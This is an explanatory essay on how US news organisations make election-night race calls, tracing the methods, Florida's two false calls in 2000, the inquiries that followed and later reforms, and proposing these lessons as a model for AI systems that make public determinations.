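# Election Night Race Calls as a Model for AI Systems That Make Public Determinations

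## What a race call is and who acts on it

In the United States, a race call is a news organisation's public statement that a candidate has won an election, issued before officials make the result final. Thousands of local offices run American elections under standards that each state sets, and no national body collects and releases their results as they come in, according to WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years*, an explainer by the Associated Press (AP). News organisations do this work instead. The AP, a news agency that supplies other outlets, has done it since 1848, when it declared Zachary Taylor the next president. In a modern general election it declares winners in about 5,000 contested races, from the presidency to every state legislative seat, according to its page *How we declare winners*.

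### Count, call and certification

Election night coverage blurs the count, the call and certification, which different people produce. The count is the running tally of ballots that local officials have processed. The AP assembles it from state and county websites and from reporters it hires to collect results from counties and precincts and send them in by phone or electronically. In a general election, it may update its tally 21,000 times an hour. The call is a judgement about how that tally will end, made by the analysts on a news organisation's decision desk. Only certification has legal force. It is the act by which election officials make the result final, typically weeks after the vote.

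Several organisations can share one vote count and still call races separately. TheWrap's *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections* reported that ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN joined Fox News in using the AP's count for those elections, but each network kept its own decision desk.

A caller can use simple arithmetic to name a winner before all the ballots are counted. Suppose a candidate in a two-way race leads by 50,000 votes and 40,000 ballots remain. The trailing candidate would lose even if she won every remaining ballot, so the outcome is certain. If 200,000 ballots remain, she needs more than 125,000 of them, or 62.5 percent. Whether she can get that depends on where the ballots come from and how people cast them. Since 2020, Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to vote by mail, so 62.5 percent may be ordinary for a Democrat in one batch of ballots and unrealistic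 in another. The number of ballots cast but not yet counted, called the outstanding vote, is often an estimate because many places don't publish an exact figure.

The AP considers a race won when the trailing candidates no longer have a path to victory, and it insists that its calls are not projections. Television networks have long called theirs projections. A viewer learns from either a call or a projection that the race is over.

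### Who acts on a call

Candidates are the most visible audience for a race call. In 2000, Vice President Al Gore phoned George W. Bush to concede after the networks called Florida, and with it the presidency, for Bush (Patterson 2003, *Diminishing Returns*). Gore soon withdrew his concession, and the networks retracted the call. Foreign governments respond about as quickly. The AP declared Joe Biden the winner of the 2020 election at 11:26 a.m. on 7 November, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, congratulated him the same day, more than five weeks before the Electoral College voted.

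Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and some use race calls to decide when an election contract pays. Polymarket's 2024 presidential market resolved when the AP, Fox and NBC had all called the election for the same candidate, according to Fortune (2024). Kalshi may settle a contract on an American election early once four of eight named news organisations have declared a winner and none of the eight has contradicted them. Requiring several calls protects against an error by one organisation, but less so against an error that several make together. In 2000, all five television networks on Kalshi's list called Florida for Bush, and the AP's refusal to call the state would not obviously have counted as a contradiction under Kalshi's rule.

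These contracts now cover nearly every congressional race. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that bettors had put at least a dollar on 460 of the 470 congressional seats up for election in 2026. In 2024, Kalshi offered markets on 9 percent of races and Polymarket on 16 percent. The AP has agreed to supply its vote counts and race calls directly to Kalshi.

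Voters whose polls are still open also act on calls. The United States spans several time zones, so a presidential race can look settled in the East while people in California are still deciding whether to vote.

### Two errors and two ways of declining

One of the two errors a caller can make is a false call, which names the wrong winner or names a winner before the evidence supports one. A call made too early is still a bad call even if the named candidate goes on to win. Bush did eventually win Florida in 2000, for example, but nobody could have been sure of his margin when the networks called the state for him at about two in the morning.

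The opposite error is a needlessly late call, which a desk withholds after the evidence has become sufficient. Most slow calls are not errors, because some states count slowly. But even a justified wait has a downside. On the morning of the 2026 midterms, CBS News told readers in *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026) that a long wait was normal and no sign of fraud, though some candidates might claim otherwise. A desk that prolongs the wait needlessly leaves room for those claims.

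How much a late call matters depends on how late it is. James Risser, one of three outsiders whom CNN asked to review its performance in 2000, told Congress that viewers do not care about a few minutes' difference between networks (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Election Night Coverage by the Networks*, 2001). A delay of several days does matter. A desk could avoid almost all false calls by waiting for certification, but its calls would then be useless.

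Race callers can give two formal answers short of a call. A race is "too early to call" while officials are still counting votes that could decide it, and more counting will probably settle it. A race is "too close to call" when the ordinary count is nearly finished without a clear winner and the only ballots left are late-arriving absentee ballots and provisional ones, which officials set aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. The AP made "too close to call" an official designation in 2019, and Michigan Public (2020) carried a notice from the radio network NPR saying that NPR would describe every other uncalled race as "too early to call". Explicitly declining to make a determination because the evidence is insufficient is called abstention.

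### Projections before 1990

Computers came to election night in 1952, and the first well-known result was a needlessly late call. CBS used a UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. The machine was in Philadelphia, while a newsman in New York sat at a mock-up of its console (Bochannek, 2012, *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*). The statistician Max Woodbury had built a model to forecast the final result from early returns. Most people expected a close race, but early in the evening the model put the odds at 100 to 1 in Dwight Eisenhower's favor. Either CBS or the manufacturer, Remington Rand, held the forecast back (it is unclear which), and Eisenhower won by 442 electoral votes to 89. After midnight, a company representative admitted on air that they should have had the nerve to believe the machine.

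NBC used a smaller computer, the Monrobot, that night and also got a forecast of a landslide. It replaced the computer with a good reporter in 1954, but all three networks were using computers by the 1956 election, according to WRVO (2012), a public radio station. Patterson is unimpressed by these early successes because Eisenhower's margins were so large that even a crude model was almost certain to pick the winner. The close election of 1960 was a better test. Early that evening, the networks' model led them to announce that Richard Nixon would probably win, but John F. Kennedy did.

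NBC did the most serious statistical work. In 1960 its owner, RCA, hired the consulting firm CEIR to develop a fast projection procedure, and the consultants included Woodbury and John Tukey, one of the leading statisticians of the century. Tukey ran his own team from the 1962 congressional elections onward. *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (Fienberg, 2011) gives the fullest account of the team's method, drawing partly on the recollections of team member David Brillinger.

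The team took each county's base value from the past election that political scientists judged most like the current one. It also had pre-election polls and experts' predictions. As partial county returns and complete results from selected precincts arrived, the statisticians measured the swing, the change in the gap between the two parties since the base election. A second model projected turnout, which proved harder to forecast than the candidates' shares. The team needed to estimate both swing and turnout because a state's result is the sum of its counties' margins, each weighted by the number of people who voted there.

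The difficulty was that early returns are sparse. A county may have reported two precincts, or none. Tukey's answer was what he called "borrowing strength", or using the places that had reported to improve the estimate for those that had barely begun. In the usual modern form of the idea, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that grows as a county's own votes come in:

estimated swing = *w* × (swing in the county's own returns) + (1 − *w*) × (average swing in comparable counties)

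Suppose Democrats won a county by 10 points in the base election. Its first precincts show a swing of 8 points to the Republicans, while similar counties average 3. If *w*, the weight on the county's own swing, is 0.2, the estimated swing is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3, or 4 points, and the projected Democratic margin is 6. The low weight limits how far a few unusual precincts can move the estimate. Later in the night, when *w* is near 1, the estimate depends almost entirely on the county's own votes.

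Brillinger recalled that the uncertainties mattered as much as the estimates, and the team had to derive its own formulas for them because none existed in the literature. Statisticians also looked over the early returns for anomalies that local circumstances might explain. Whenever colleagues asked to publish, Tukey replied that it was "too soon" and that the techniques were proprietary, so nobody outside can say exactly what formulas NBC used. The team was proud of calling close races earlier and more accurately than its rivals, but that is its own assessment, and outsiders could not examine its methods.

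Exit polls, which survey voters as they leave their polling places, then gave desks evidence before officials had counted any ballots. According to *Explaining Exit Polls* (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), pollsters draw a sample of precincts, and an interviewer at each one asks, say, every third or fifth voter to fill out a short questionnaire privately. Patterson traces the networks' use of exit polls to 1964, while Moore, in *New Exit Poll Consortium Vindication for Exit Poll Inventor*, credits them to the pollster Warren Mitofsky, at CBS in 1967. Unlike a count, an exit poll depends on voters agreeing to take part. Slightly less than half of those approached do, and those who refuse may vote differently.

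On election night in 1980, NBC used its exit polls to announce shortly after 8 p.m. Eastern time that Ronald Reagan would be president, nearly three hours before polls closed on the West Coast. The call was correct, and hardly reckless given Reagan's landslide, so it fits neither of the two errors. Democrats objected to its timing, arguing that their supporters in the West had stayed home and that local candidates had lost as a result.

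Delli Carpini (1984), in *Scooping the Voters?*, tested the complaint on all 435 congressional districts. He measured how far each district's 1980 vote departed from its average over four presidential election years, then compared districts whose polls were still open at the time of the call with those whose polls had closed. The call appeared to have had a small but measurable effect on turnout and a somewhat larger one on the Democratic vote. As many as fourteen House races had margins smaller than the estimated effect. Other researchers, using other data, found anything from no effect to a possible fall of 6 to 12 percent.

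Delli Carpini acknowledged that he could not separate the effect of the call from that of President Jimmy Carter's televised concession, which came while westerners were still voting. They had one hour left according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (1)* and two according to Patterson, who blames the concession for the drop in turnout. The evidence is too mixed to show that the call cost anyone a seat, but it leaves open the possibility that a true statement made too soon changes the behaviour of people who still have a decision to make.

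Congress held more than a dozen hearings on early calls in the 1980s. Representative Ed Markey promoted a uniform national poll closing time, which never became law. The networks did agree not to make projections from exit polls until most of the polls in a state had closed.

Each network was paying for its own exit polls, and by the late 1980s the cost had become hard to justify. In 1990 ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN launched a joint operation, Voter Research & Surveys, with Mitofsky as director. In 1993 they merged it with their shared vote-counting operation to form Voter News Service (VNS), the consortium that supplied the data behind the failures in Florida in 2000. Pooling saved money, but it also meant that an error in the shared data could reach every decision desk at once.

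### The AI call

Computers have supplied evidence for race calls since 1952, but people have decided whether to air the calls. AI systems now issue public statements, some of which reach their audience without going through a decision desk. An AI call is an unhedged statement by an AI system that a matter is settled, which people or machines act on before anyone checks it. For example, a chatbot makes an AI call if it states that a candidate has won and a reader or a trading program immediately acts on the statement, whether or not it is true. A reply that the candidate will "probably" win is not an AI call because it is hedged, and neither is a summary that an editor verifies before publishing.

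An AI call resembles a race call in that a trusted source declares a matter closed before any official finding, and the audience acts before it can know whether the source was right. News organisations have had more than seventy years of computer-aided election nights, some of them humiliating, to work out rules for making such calls responsibly. Which of the rules that make a race call trustworthy would also make an AI call trustworthy?

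## Florida in 2000: two wrong calls in one night

On the night of 7 November 2000, the television networks called Florida for Al Gore, retracted the call, then called the state for George W. Bush and retracted that call too. Florida's 25 electoral votes were enough to decide the presidency. The fullest record of the night comes from the February 2001 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where the heads of the networks, the AP and VNS testified alongside outside reviewers.

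### How VNS made a projection

According to *The Case for Caution* (Konner, 2003), VNS picked 120 of Florida's 5,885 precincts to mirror the state, arranged for quick reports of their results, and ran exit polls in 45 of them. Joan Konner, a former dean of Columbia University's journalism school, was one of the three outsiders who reviewed the night for CNN.

Before the polls closed, VNS had little data besides the exit poll. As the sample precincts finished counting, VNS replaced their exit poll figures in its models with the actual votes. It also collected running vote totals from every county for use in other models. Wherever it had both an exit poll and a real count from the same precinct, it compared the two to measure the size and direction of the exit poll's error.

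VNS could not simply add up its sample precincts, because a small sample may lean a few points further towards one party than the state does. It corrected for this with a ratio estimator, which scales the current vote by a past election whose result is already known everywhere. In its textbook form, the calculation for each party is:

estimated statewide vote = party's statewide vote in the past race × (party's vote in the sample precincts now ÷ party's vote in the same precincts in the past race)

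The choice of past race can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sample precincts have just given the Democrat 5,200 votes and the Republican 4,800.

| Invented example (Democrat / Republican) | Using past race A | Using past race B |
|---|---|---|
| Sample precincts in the past race | 4,500 / 5,500 | 5,100 / 4,900 |
| Whole state in the past race | 450,000 / 550,000 | 490,000 / 510,000 |
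| Estimate for the whole state now | 520,000 / 480,000 | 499,608 / 499,592 |

With race A, the Democrat's estimate is 450,000 × (5,200 ÷ 4,500), or 520,000 votes, and she leads by four points. The sample precincts voted exactly as the state did in that race, so their current vote needs no correction. With race B, the same new ballots produce a tie, because the sample precincts were two points more Democratic than the state in that race and the estimator takes about two points off the Democrat's share.

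VNS sent the decision desks screens showing its models' estimate of a candidate's lead, a measure of the uncertainty in that estimate, and a critical value, or "crit number", which was the minimum the figures had to reach to justify a call. VNS aimed for a one-in-200 risk of error (99.5 percent confidence). Its own analysts made projections from these screens, and each network's desk could call a race before VNS, after it or not at all.

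A critical value protects a decision desk against wrong calls only if the uncertainty shown on the screen is accurate. Suppose the screen shows that a lead must exceed five points to be safe, but the calculation omits some sources of error and the safe minimum is really eight. A six-point lead would then pass when it should fail, and the analyst would have no way of seeing the mistake.

### The Gore call

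Florida spans two time zones, so most of its polls closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time and those in the western Panhandle closed an hour later. At 6:40 the exit poll had Gore ahead, but not by enough for a call. The AP's editors expected a very close race, so they were sceptical when they saw Gore ahead by more than six points shortly after seven, and they waited for real votes.

By 7:40 VNS had actual counts from eight sample precincts. These counts reduced the models' margin of error and seemed to show that the exit poll had understated Gore's lead. NBC called Florida for Gore at 7:49, CBS at 7:50, and Fox and VNS at 7:52. ABC's radio network followed at 7:55, but its television network was in a commercial break and local programming and did not announce the call until just after 8:00.

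The AP also called Florida for Gore, at 7:53, but refused to join the call for Bush later that night. Louis Boccardi, its president, told the House committee that the Gore call was the AP's only wrong projection on election night. He blamed flawed data and analysis from VNS but took full responsibility.

Three errors lay behind the call for Gore. First, the exit poll had overstated his lead. Konner reports that it was off by 16 points in Tampa and well off in Miami too. Comparing the poll with real votes should have caught this, but the first precincts to report were unusual, and there the poll erred in the other direction, so a desk that trusted the comparison became more confident in a wrong number.

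VNS's software added to the error by selecting the 1998 election for governor, which Bush's brother Jeb had won, as the past race that best matched 2000. Ted Savaglio, VNS's director, said that comparisons with the 1996 presidential race would have prevented the call.

VNS also misjudged the absentee vote. It had surveyed absentee voters by telephone in California, Oregon and Washington, but in Florida it relied on a rough estimate. In a confidential report described in Deseret News' *Election night vote service examines Florida errors* (2000), VNS acknowledged that it had no reliable way to estimate the number of Florida's absentee ballots. According to Konner, VNS expected absentee ballots to make up 7.5 percent of the vote and to be 15.3 points more Republican than the election-day vote, but they made up 12 percent and were 23.7 points more Republican. If those gaps describe the margin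 between the candidates, VNS expected absentee ballots to cut Gore's statewide margin by 0.075 × 15.3, or about 1.1 points, but they cut it by 0.12 × 23.7, or about 2.8. This mistake alone would have overstated Gore's margin by 1.7 points in a state that was virtually tied.

Savaglio told the committee that no single factor would have caused the false call. ABC's review similarly concluded that if any one of the three errors had not occurred, its desk probably would not have had enough evidence to make the call. VNS's internal report put some of the blame on "bad luck", according to CBS News' *More Money Would Have Helped*. That is partly right, since the errors could have offset one another but instead all favored Gore. But the one-in-200 guideline covered only chance in choosing precincts and voters, not a badly matched past race or a wrong guess about absentee ballots. Ben Wattenberg,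 another member of CNN's panel, testified that the Florida exit poll was off by 7.6 points and thought the odds against such a miss were closer to one in 10,000 than one in 200. A mistake in calculating the odds is a likelier explanation for such a miss than bad luck.

The call for Gore stood for more than two hours. At 8:10 and 8:40 the models still showed him comfortably ahead. By 9:10, with 36 percent of the county vote in, his lead in the precinct models was shrinking. CBS's desk realised at about 9:20 that the Tampa exit poll had overstated Gore's lead and that the count from Duval County was probably wrong, according to CBS News' *Why Network Calls Were Wrong*. Officials in Duval had made a keypunch error that gave Gore 40,000 extra votes, and VNS's computer kept projecting a Gore victory until they fixed it. VNS began to warn its members at about 9:40. CBS retracted its call at 9:54,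 the AP at 9:59, ABC at about 10:00 and NBC at 10:16.

### The Bush call

ABC's review found that for the next few hours, until 1:40 a.m., all but one of the models pointed to Gore. The exception, which used the actual county counts, pointed to Bush.

By 2:10 VNS had reports from 96 percent of precincts. Bush led by about 50,000 votes and VNS estimated that 180,000 were outstanding. In a two-way race, a candidate who trails by *L* votes with *N* outstanding needs a share of the outstanding vote greater than:

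½ + *L* ÷ (2 × *N*)

Gore therefore needed 63.9 percent of the remaining votes (½ + 50,000 ÷ 360,000). Warren Mitofsky, who ran the desk that CBS and CNN shared, thought this settled the matter. "You can't make up 50,000 out of 180,000," he told the journalism professor Philip Meyer (Meyer, in *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*). His reasoning was sound, but the figures for Bush's lead and the number of votes left to count were both wrong.

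The lead was wrong because of a single precinct in Volusia County. Voters there marked paper ballots, and a scanner stored the running count on a memory card. Precincts sent their results to county headquarters by modem, but Precinct 216 had modem trouble, so workers fed its card, which was faulty, directly into the central computer. An election watcher said that Gore's count had just dropped. Deanie Lowe, the county's elections supervisor, replied, "You must be seeing things." Then a second observer noticed the same thing, and Lowe ordered a review of every precinct.

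At 1:24 a.m. the review found that precinct 216, which had 585 registered voters, had recorded 2,813 votes for Bush and minus 16,022 for Gore. The true result was 22 for Bush and 193 for Gore. The error had taken 16,215 votes from Gore and given 2,791 to Bush, so it inflated Bush's statewide lead by 19,006.

Officials in Volusia knew about the problem some fifty minutes before the networks called the state, but the correction did not reach VNS's count or the AP's in time. The error should have been easy to detect. No precinct can cast more votes than it has voters, though VNS worked mainly with county totals, which hid the impossible precinct figure. Even so, a county total that drops by thousands is suspicious, because a running total almost never falls except when somebody corrects a mistake.

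The estimate of the outstanding vote was wrong as well. Boccardi told the committee that turnout was higher than VNS had forecast, and that about twice as many votes were outstanding as the 180,000 on its screens. Correcting either number makes Gore's task much easier:

| Bush's lead | Outstanding vote | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (as shown) | 180,000 (as shown) | 63.9% |
| 30,000 (Volusia corrected) | 180,000 | 58.3% |
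| 50,000 | 360,000 (Boccardi's figure) | 56.9% |
| 30,000 | 360,000 | 54.2% |

Many of the uncounted ballots were in heavily Democratic areas, where 54 percent for Gore would not be unusual. ABC later told the committee that it would not have made the call if only one of the two errors had occurred. Meyer makes a similar point about the lead: VNS's model correctly forecast that the remaining ballots would cut Bush's margin by 30,000, so with the correct starting margin of about 30,000, it would have projected a tie.

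Boccardi may have overstated the outstanding vote when he put it at twice VNS's estimate. The AP gave the committee a log of its own Florida count, which allows a rough check. The AP's count for the two main candidates grew by about 270,000 votes between 2:02 and 4:52 a.m., and by about 217,000 between 2:12 and 4:52. Both figures include the Volusia correction. The AP and VNS kept separate tallies, so the AP may already have counted some ballots that VNS had not. VNS's estimate was too low on any of these measures, but it may have missed anywhere from a sixth to half of the outstanding vote.

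The same log records how quickly Bush's lead was disappearing:

| Time (a.m.) | Bush's lead in the AP's count | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| 1:02 | 112,581 | |
| 1:52 | 56,486 | |
| 2:12 | 47,854 | ABC's desk saw that Gore needed over 63% |
| 2:16 | 30,513 | Networks began calling Florida for Bush |
| 2:22 | 15,359 | All five networks had made the call |
| 3:02 | 6,365 | |
| 3:12 | 1,680 | The AP had just warned editors that the lead could change |
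| 4:02 | 2,478 | NBC had just retracted its call |

The sharp drop in Bush's lead between 2:12 and 2:16 probably includes the Volusia correction, since Gore gained 21,177 votes in those four minutes and Bush gained only 3,836.

Gore came very close to erasing Bush's lead, which the desks had thought impossible. Without the Volusia error, that lead would have been 28,848 votes at 2:12. To erase it, Gore needed about 57.1 percent of the ballots that the AP added over the next two hours and forty minutes. He won about 56.6 percent, which left him 1,888 votes behind.

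### Why VNS and the AP held back

Fox called Florida for Bush first. NBC and CBS followed at 2:17 a.m. and ABC at 2:20. CNN, which shared CBS's decision desk, also made the call. Neither VNS nor the AP joined them.

The AP saw the same VNS estimate of 180,000 outstanding votes, and its own count still contained the Volusia error. But it held off calling the race because its reporters and editors in Miami and Washington believed, Boccardi testified, that Gore still had a slim chance. They knew that many of the uncounted ballots were in heavily Democratic precincts, and they had watched Bush's lead fall by more than half in an hour.

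Many newspapers were already past their deadlines, and editors who had seen the networks declare Bush the winner rang the AP to demand why it had not done the same. At 3:11 the AP told them in a note that uncounted votes in Broward and Palm Beach counties could still change the lead.

VNS's reasons are less clear. It did not think its data justified the Bush call that five of its customers made, and Konner writes that it was acutely aware of the errors in its system earlier in the evening. But when Meyer wrote his account, Murray Edelman, VNS's editorial director, would not discuss the case. Representative John Dingell, the committee's senior Democrat, later asked why VNS had not warned its members against the call, and VNS declined to answer on First Amendment grounds.

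The networks may have copied one another. Meyer compares them to baby ducks falling into line behind Fox. The networks created VNS to make calls for all of them, but in 1994 ABC set up its own decision desk and the others followed, so each network had analysts competing to interpret the same data. David Westin, the president of ABC News, admitted to the committee that a network faces a lot of pressure when four competitors have named the next president and it has not.

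Mitofsky, on the other hand, insisted that he would have made the call without hearing anyone else's. This is plausible, because five desks that look at the same screens and apply similar rules will reach the same conclusion at about the same time, even if none knows what the others are doing. The timing of the calls therefore doesn't show whether the desks copied each other or made the same error independently, and probably both happened.

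*The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center study of the broadcasts, concludes that the networks largely failed to acknowledge their common reliance on VNS and gave the impression that five separate research efforts had reached the same answer. Viewers who switched channels to check the call could not tell that they were consulting the same source again.

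Some of the networks had misunderstood their own safeguards. ABC, for example, wrongly believed on election night that VNS's models included the AP's separate vote count as a check. Dingell also raised with ABC the claim that its two outside experts had thought neither Florida call was justified, and that the journalist in charge of the desk had overruled them. ABC replied that the data had supported both calls and declined to discuss its deliberations.

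### What the inquiries found

VNS's owners hired the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a non-profit research organisation in North Carolina, to review VNS's methods. CNN appointed a panel of Konner, Wattenberg and James Risser, a former newspaper journalist. CBS's panel consisted of two of its own executives and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, the dean of the University of Pennsylvania's communication school.

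RTI sent six statisticians and survey specialists, none of whom had significant experience with VNS or with election-day voting. They judged most of VNS's methods sound. They recalculated the standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, and found that VNS had accounted for this variation properly. But the screens omitted other important kinds of error, so the true risk of a false call in a close race could be substantially higher than even an analyst who read the screen correctly would think.

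RTI traced the two false calls to four main sources: the absentee estimate, bias in the ratio estimator, the estimate of what Gore needed from the outstanding vote, and the county reports. Paul Biemer, who presented the findings to the committee, explained that ratio estimators are more biased in small samples, and that 45 exit poll precincts were too few for accurate state-level results. Nonresponse may also have been a problem, since the average response rate to VNS's exit polls had fallen from 60 percent in 1992 to 51 percent in 2000. Calculations based on sample size can't detect the bias that nonresponse can cause.

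RTI also criticised the decision rules as unsuited to data that keep arriving all night, because each time a desk checks its threshold, it has another chance to be wrong. RTI's analysis covered only Florida because officials in other states did not supply their data in time, and the reviewers did not independently verify everything that VNS gave them.

Some Republicans suspected the networks of bias. Billy Tauzin, the committee's Republican chairman, had accused them of delaying calls in states that Bush won. CBS responded with a tally of its calls. In the 29 states with a final margin of ten points or more, it had called 15 for Bush and 11 for Gore as soon as the polls closed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Bush won the other three, where the race had looked closer at closing time than it turned out to be. CBS's panel found no evidence of intentional or unintentional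 bias in the timing of its calls (CBS News' *Election Night*). CNN's panel and RTI found no deliberate bias either, and by the time of the hearing Tauzin agreed.

The exit polls had a statistical bias, meaning a tendency to miss in one direction. Mitofsky and his partner Joe Lenski calculated that the polls overstated Gore's vote in 22 states and Bush's in nine. VNS objected that the direction varies from state to state and from year to year. ABC's analysts put the average national skew at 1.4 points in 2000, down from about 5 in 1992. The error in Florida was several times larger than that average.

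Fox's desk raised a separate question about conflict of interest, because its head, John Ellis, was Bush's first cousin and spoke to both Bush brothers that night. Roger Ailes, Fox's chairman, described those conversations to the committee as a journalist talking to his very good sources. He added that all four members of the desk had to agree before recommending a call, and that a news executive then had to approve it. Ellis had written in a newspaper column the year before that he put loyalty to his cousin ahead of loyalty to his readers. When Dingell sent her the column, Konner replied that Ellis had a real conflict of interest and should not have had a decision-making role. No inquiry found that he had distorted the call, and the other networks made the same call from the same numbers. Even so, the family tie made Fox's false call for Bush harder to defend.

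CNN's reviewers were harshest about speed. They wrote that the networks had "staged a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy". Members of the decision team denied that the pressure to be first had outweighed the pressure to be right, but CNN's chairman, Tom Johnson, told the reviewers that the competitive drive to be first had played a powerful role.

Their strongest evidence is that the desks did not check freely available information. CBS's panel concluded that looking at the AP's count and the websites of state election officials would have signaled a problem. This would have taken only a few minutes. CBS's desk worked three floors away from the election studio, cut off from reporters who were following the story in Florida.

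Jamieson attributed the wrong calls to each network's overconfidence in the system it had in place (Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda*). That confidence came from the models' record before 2000, which was six errors in more than 2,000 races since the 1960s, or about one in 333, better than the one-in-200 guideline. But most of those races were not close, so an excellent overall record could hide unreliability in the few that needed careful judgement. VNS had received a warning in 1996, when its exit poll produced a false call in New Hampshire's Senate race. Outside experts studied that error and could find no general remedy. VNS and its members kept the same basic system, and in the following years VNS's only bad call began to look like an exception.

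The networks and the AP promised reforms almost at once, starting with a pledge to call no state until all its polls had closed.

### The concession and the turnout question

The Bush call quickly prompted Gore to concede, though he withdrew his concession once Bush's lead had collapsed. NBC did not retract its call until 4:00 a.m., 48 minutes after Bush's lead in the AP's count had fallen below 2,000. Florida's result stayed in dispute for five weeks, until a Supreme Court ruling ended the recount with Bush ahead by 537 votes.

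Dingell and Meyer both argue that the false call shaped that dispute. Bush entered it as the apparent winner, and Democrats who asked for recounts looked as if they were trying to overturn a result. Andrew Heyward, the president of CBS News, pointed out that the country would have gone through the same five weeks if the networks had never called Florida. He is surely right about the recount, because the margin was tiny, though that doesn't answer the complaint about appearances. Nobody can measure how much the retracted call affected public opinion, but Gore's concession to Bush was a concrete effect that would hardly have happened at that hour without the call.

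The Gore call raised the older question of whether an early call keeps voters at home. When CBS made it, 5.8 percent of Florida's precincts were still open, and all of them were due to close ten minutes later (CBS News). Neither Heyward nor John Shadegg, a Republican congressman from Arizona, offered a study of the effect on turnout. Heyward argued that an effect would be extremely difficult to show (CBS News), while Shadegg thought that Panhandle voters on their way to the polls could have heard the news and turned back.

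Bush may well have lost some votes because of the call in a very close state, but a rough calculation makes claims of many thousands hard to believe. About six million Floridians voted, 12 percent of them by absentee ballot. If the open precincts had an average number of voters, about 300,000 people voted in them on election day. If those voters were spread evenly over a twelve-hour day, a little over 4,000 voted in any ten minutes. If a tenth of the last 4,000 gave up because of the call, and two-thirds of those people favored Bush, he would have lost a net of about 130 votes. For him to lose 1,000, the call would have had to stop about three-quarters of the last 4,000 from voting. A rush before closing time would raise these numbers, but many late voters would already have been in line or would not have heard the news.

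Republicans also complained that the Gore call had depressed turnout in California and other western states, where lower turnout could have tipped close House races. Andrew Lack, the president of NBC News, told the committee that no reliable study had ever shown that western voters stay home because of results from the East. Lack's claim is too strong, given what Delli Carpini found about 1980. Westin's description of the research as inconclusive is fairer.

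Even if NBC's 1980 call kept people at home, the Florida call for Gore gave voters less reason to stay home. NBC had called the whole presidential race, whereas in 2000 the networks gave Gore one large state and still described the national contest as open. Dan Rather told CBS viewers that the Florida call made a Gore victory viable but not inevitable. No network declared a winner of the presidency until about 2:15 a.m., after all polls in the country had closed.

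## The rules adopted after 2000 and how the Associated Press decides

After the 2000 election, the networks agreed not to call any state until all its polls had closed. They had previously promised to wait only until most of a state's polls had closed, which is how they could call Florida for Gore while people in the Panhandle were still voting. The new rule does more to protect voters than to prevent wrong calls. It would have delayed the Gore call by about ten minutes, and at 8:10 the models still showed him comfortably ahead.

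The networks also decided not to call a close race on exit polls alone. This rule might not have stopped the Gore call, because by 7:49 the desks also had real counts from eight sample precincts, and those counts had made a bad exit poll look more accurate. The rule helps only if a desk takes it to require a substantial number of real votes.

Other reforms dealt with pressure from rivals. According to Next TV, CBS's panel wanted a member of senior management to run the decision desk, someone who could "withstand the competitive pressure" after other networks had made a call. The panel also proposed assigning a correspondent to examine tight races and conflicting data, and moving the desk into the election studio. NBC's report instead proposed isolating the analysts from the pace and competition of the studio.

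CBS and NBC were correcting different weaknesses. CBS's analysts had missed the news from Florida, while NBC worried that competitive pressure on the set would sway its analysts. A decision desk needs to hear from reporters in the state without hearing its competitors' calls, and its location can't guarantee both. Keeping rivals' broadcasts away from the analysts was the more direct remedy.

Carl Gottlieb of the Project for Excellence in Journalism doubted that any of this would hold, because "the temptation not to be last is always going to be very great." He also thought the networks were wrong to keep saving money by sharing one consortium.

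### The end of VNS and the leaked exit polls of 2004

VNS's exit polling system collapsed in the 2002 midterms, and in 2003 the networks and the AP replaced VNS with another consortium, the National Election Pool. Smolkin (2005), in *Lesson Learned*, reconstructed how the desks behaved in the new pool's first presidential election, between Bush and the Democrat John Kerry.

At about 2 p.m. on election day, the pool sent its first exit poll figures to subscribers, who had all promised to keep them private. By mid-afternoon the figures were on the Drudge Report, Slate and many blogs. They showed Kerry leading in Florida and Ohio, both of which he lost. The New York Times obtained an internal review by the people who ran the system and reported that the polls had their biggest partisan skew since at least 1988.

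No network called a state for Kerry based on those figures, but the polls still influenced the coverage. Commentators hinted at them on air, and The New York Times printed an analysis that relied partly on them, then dropped it from later editions when the count turned out differently. The new rules covered calls, and a newsroom could follow them and still give its audience the wrong idea of who was winning.

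The calls in 2004 were slow and differed between networks. Four years earlier, all the networks had called Florida for Bush within minutes of each other. This time ABC called Florida at 11:39 p.m. and Fox, the last of the five networks, at 12:22 a.m. Fox called Ohio for Bush at 12:41 and NBC followed at about one, but ABC, CBS and CNN did not call Ohio that night.

The disagreement over Ohio was about the number of provisional ballots. Bush led by more than 100,000 votes. Ohio's secretary of state estimated about 170,000 provisional ballots, and Democrats estimated 250,000. If those were the only ballots left and officials accepted them all, Kerry would have needed at least 79 percent of them on the first estimate and 70 percent on the second. Fox thought that was nearly impossible. Tom Hannon, CNN's political director, said his network would probably have made the call if it had known the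 number for certain. CBS also worried about lawyers who were ready to sue.

CBS and ABC later called Nevada for Bush, while Fox and NBC held back. As a result, no network gave Bush the 270 electoral votes he needed, and Fox and NBC stopped at 269. Kerry conceded that afternoon. The desks had accepted the risk of a late call to reduce the risk of a false one, and the delay did viewers little harm. Jack Pitney, a professor of government, told Smolkin it was hard to see what the country would have gained from a call an hour earlier.

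The split also suggests that the desks had stopped following one another, though CNN found its rivals' calls hard to ignore. Its anchor Wolf Blitzer kept reminding guests that CNN had not called Ohio, and they replied that other networks had, according to NYU Journalism. Shortly before 2 a.m., CNN turned Ohio green on its map to mark it as officially too close to call, which it had never done before.

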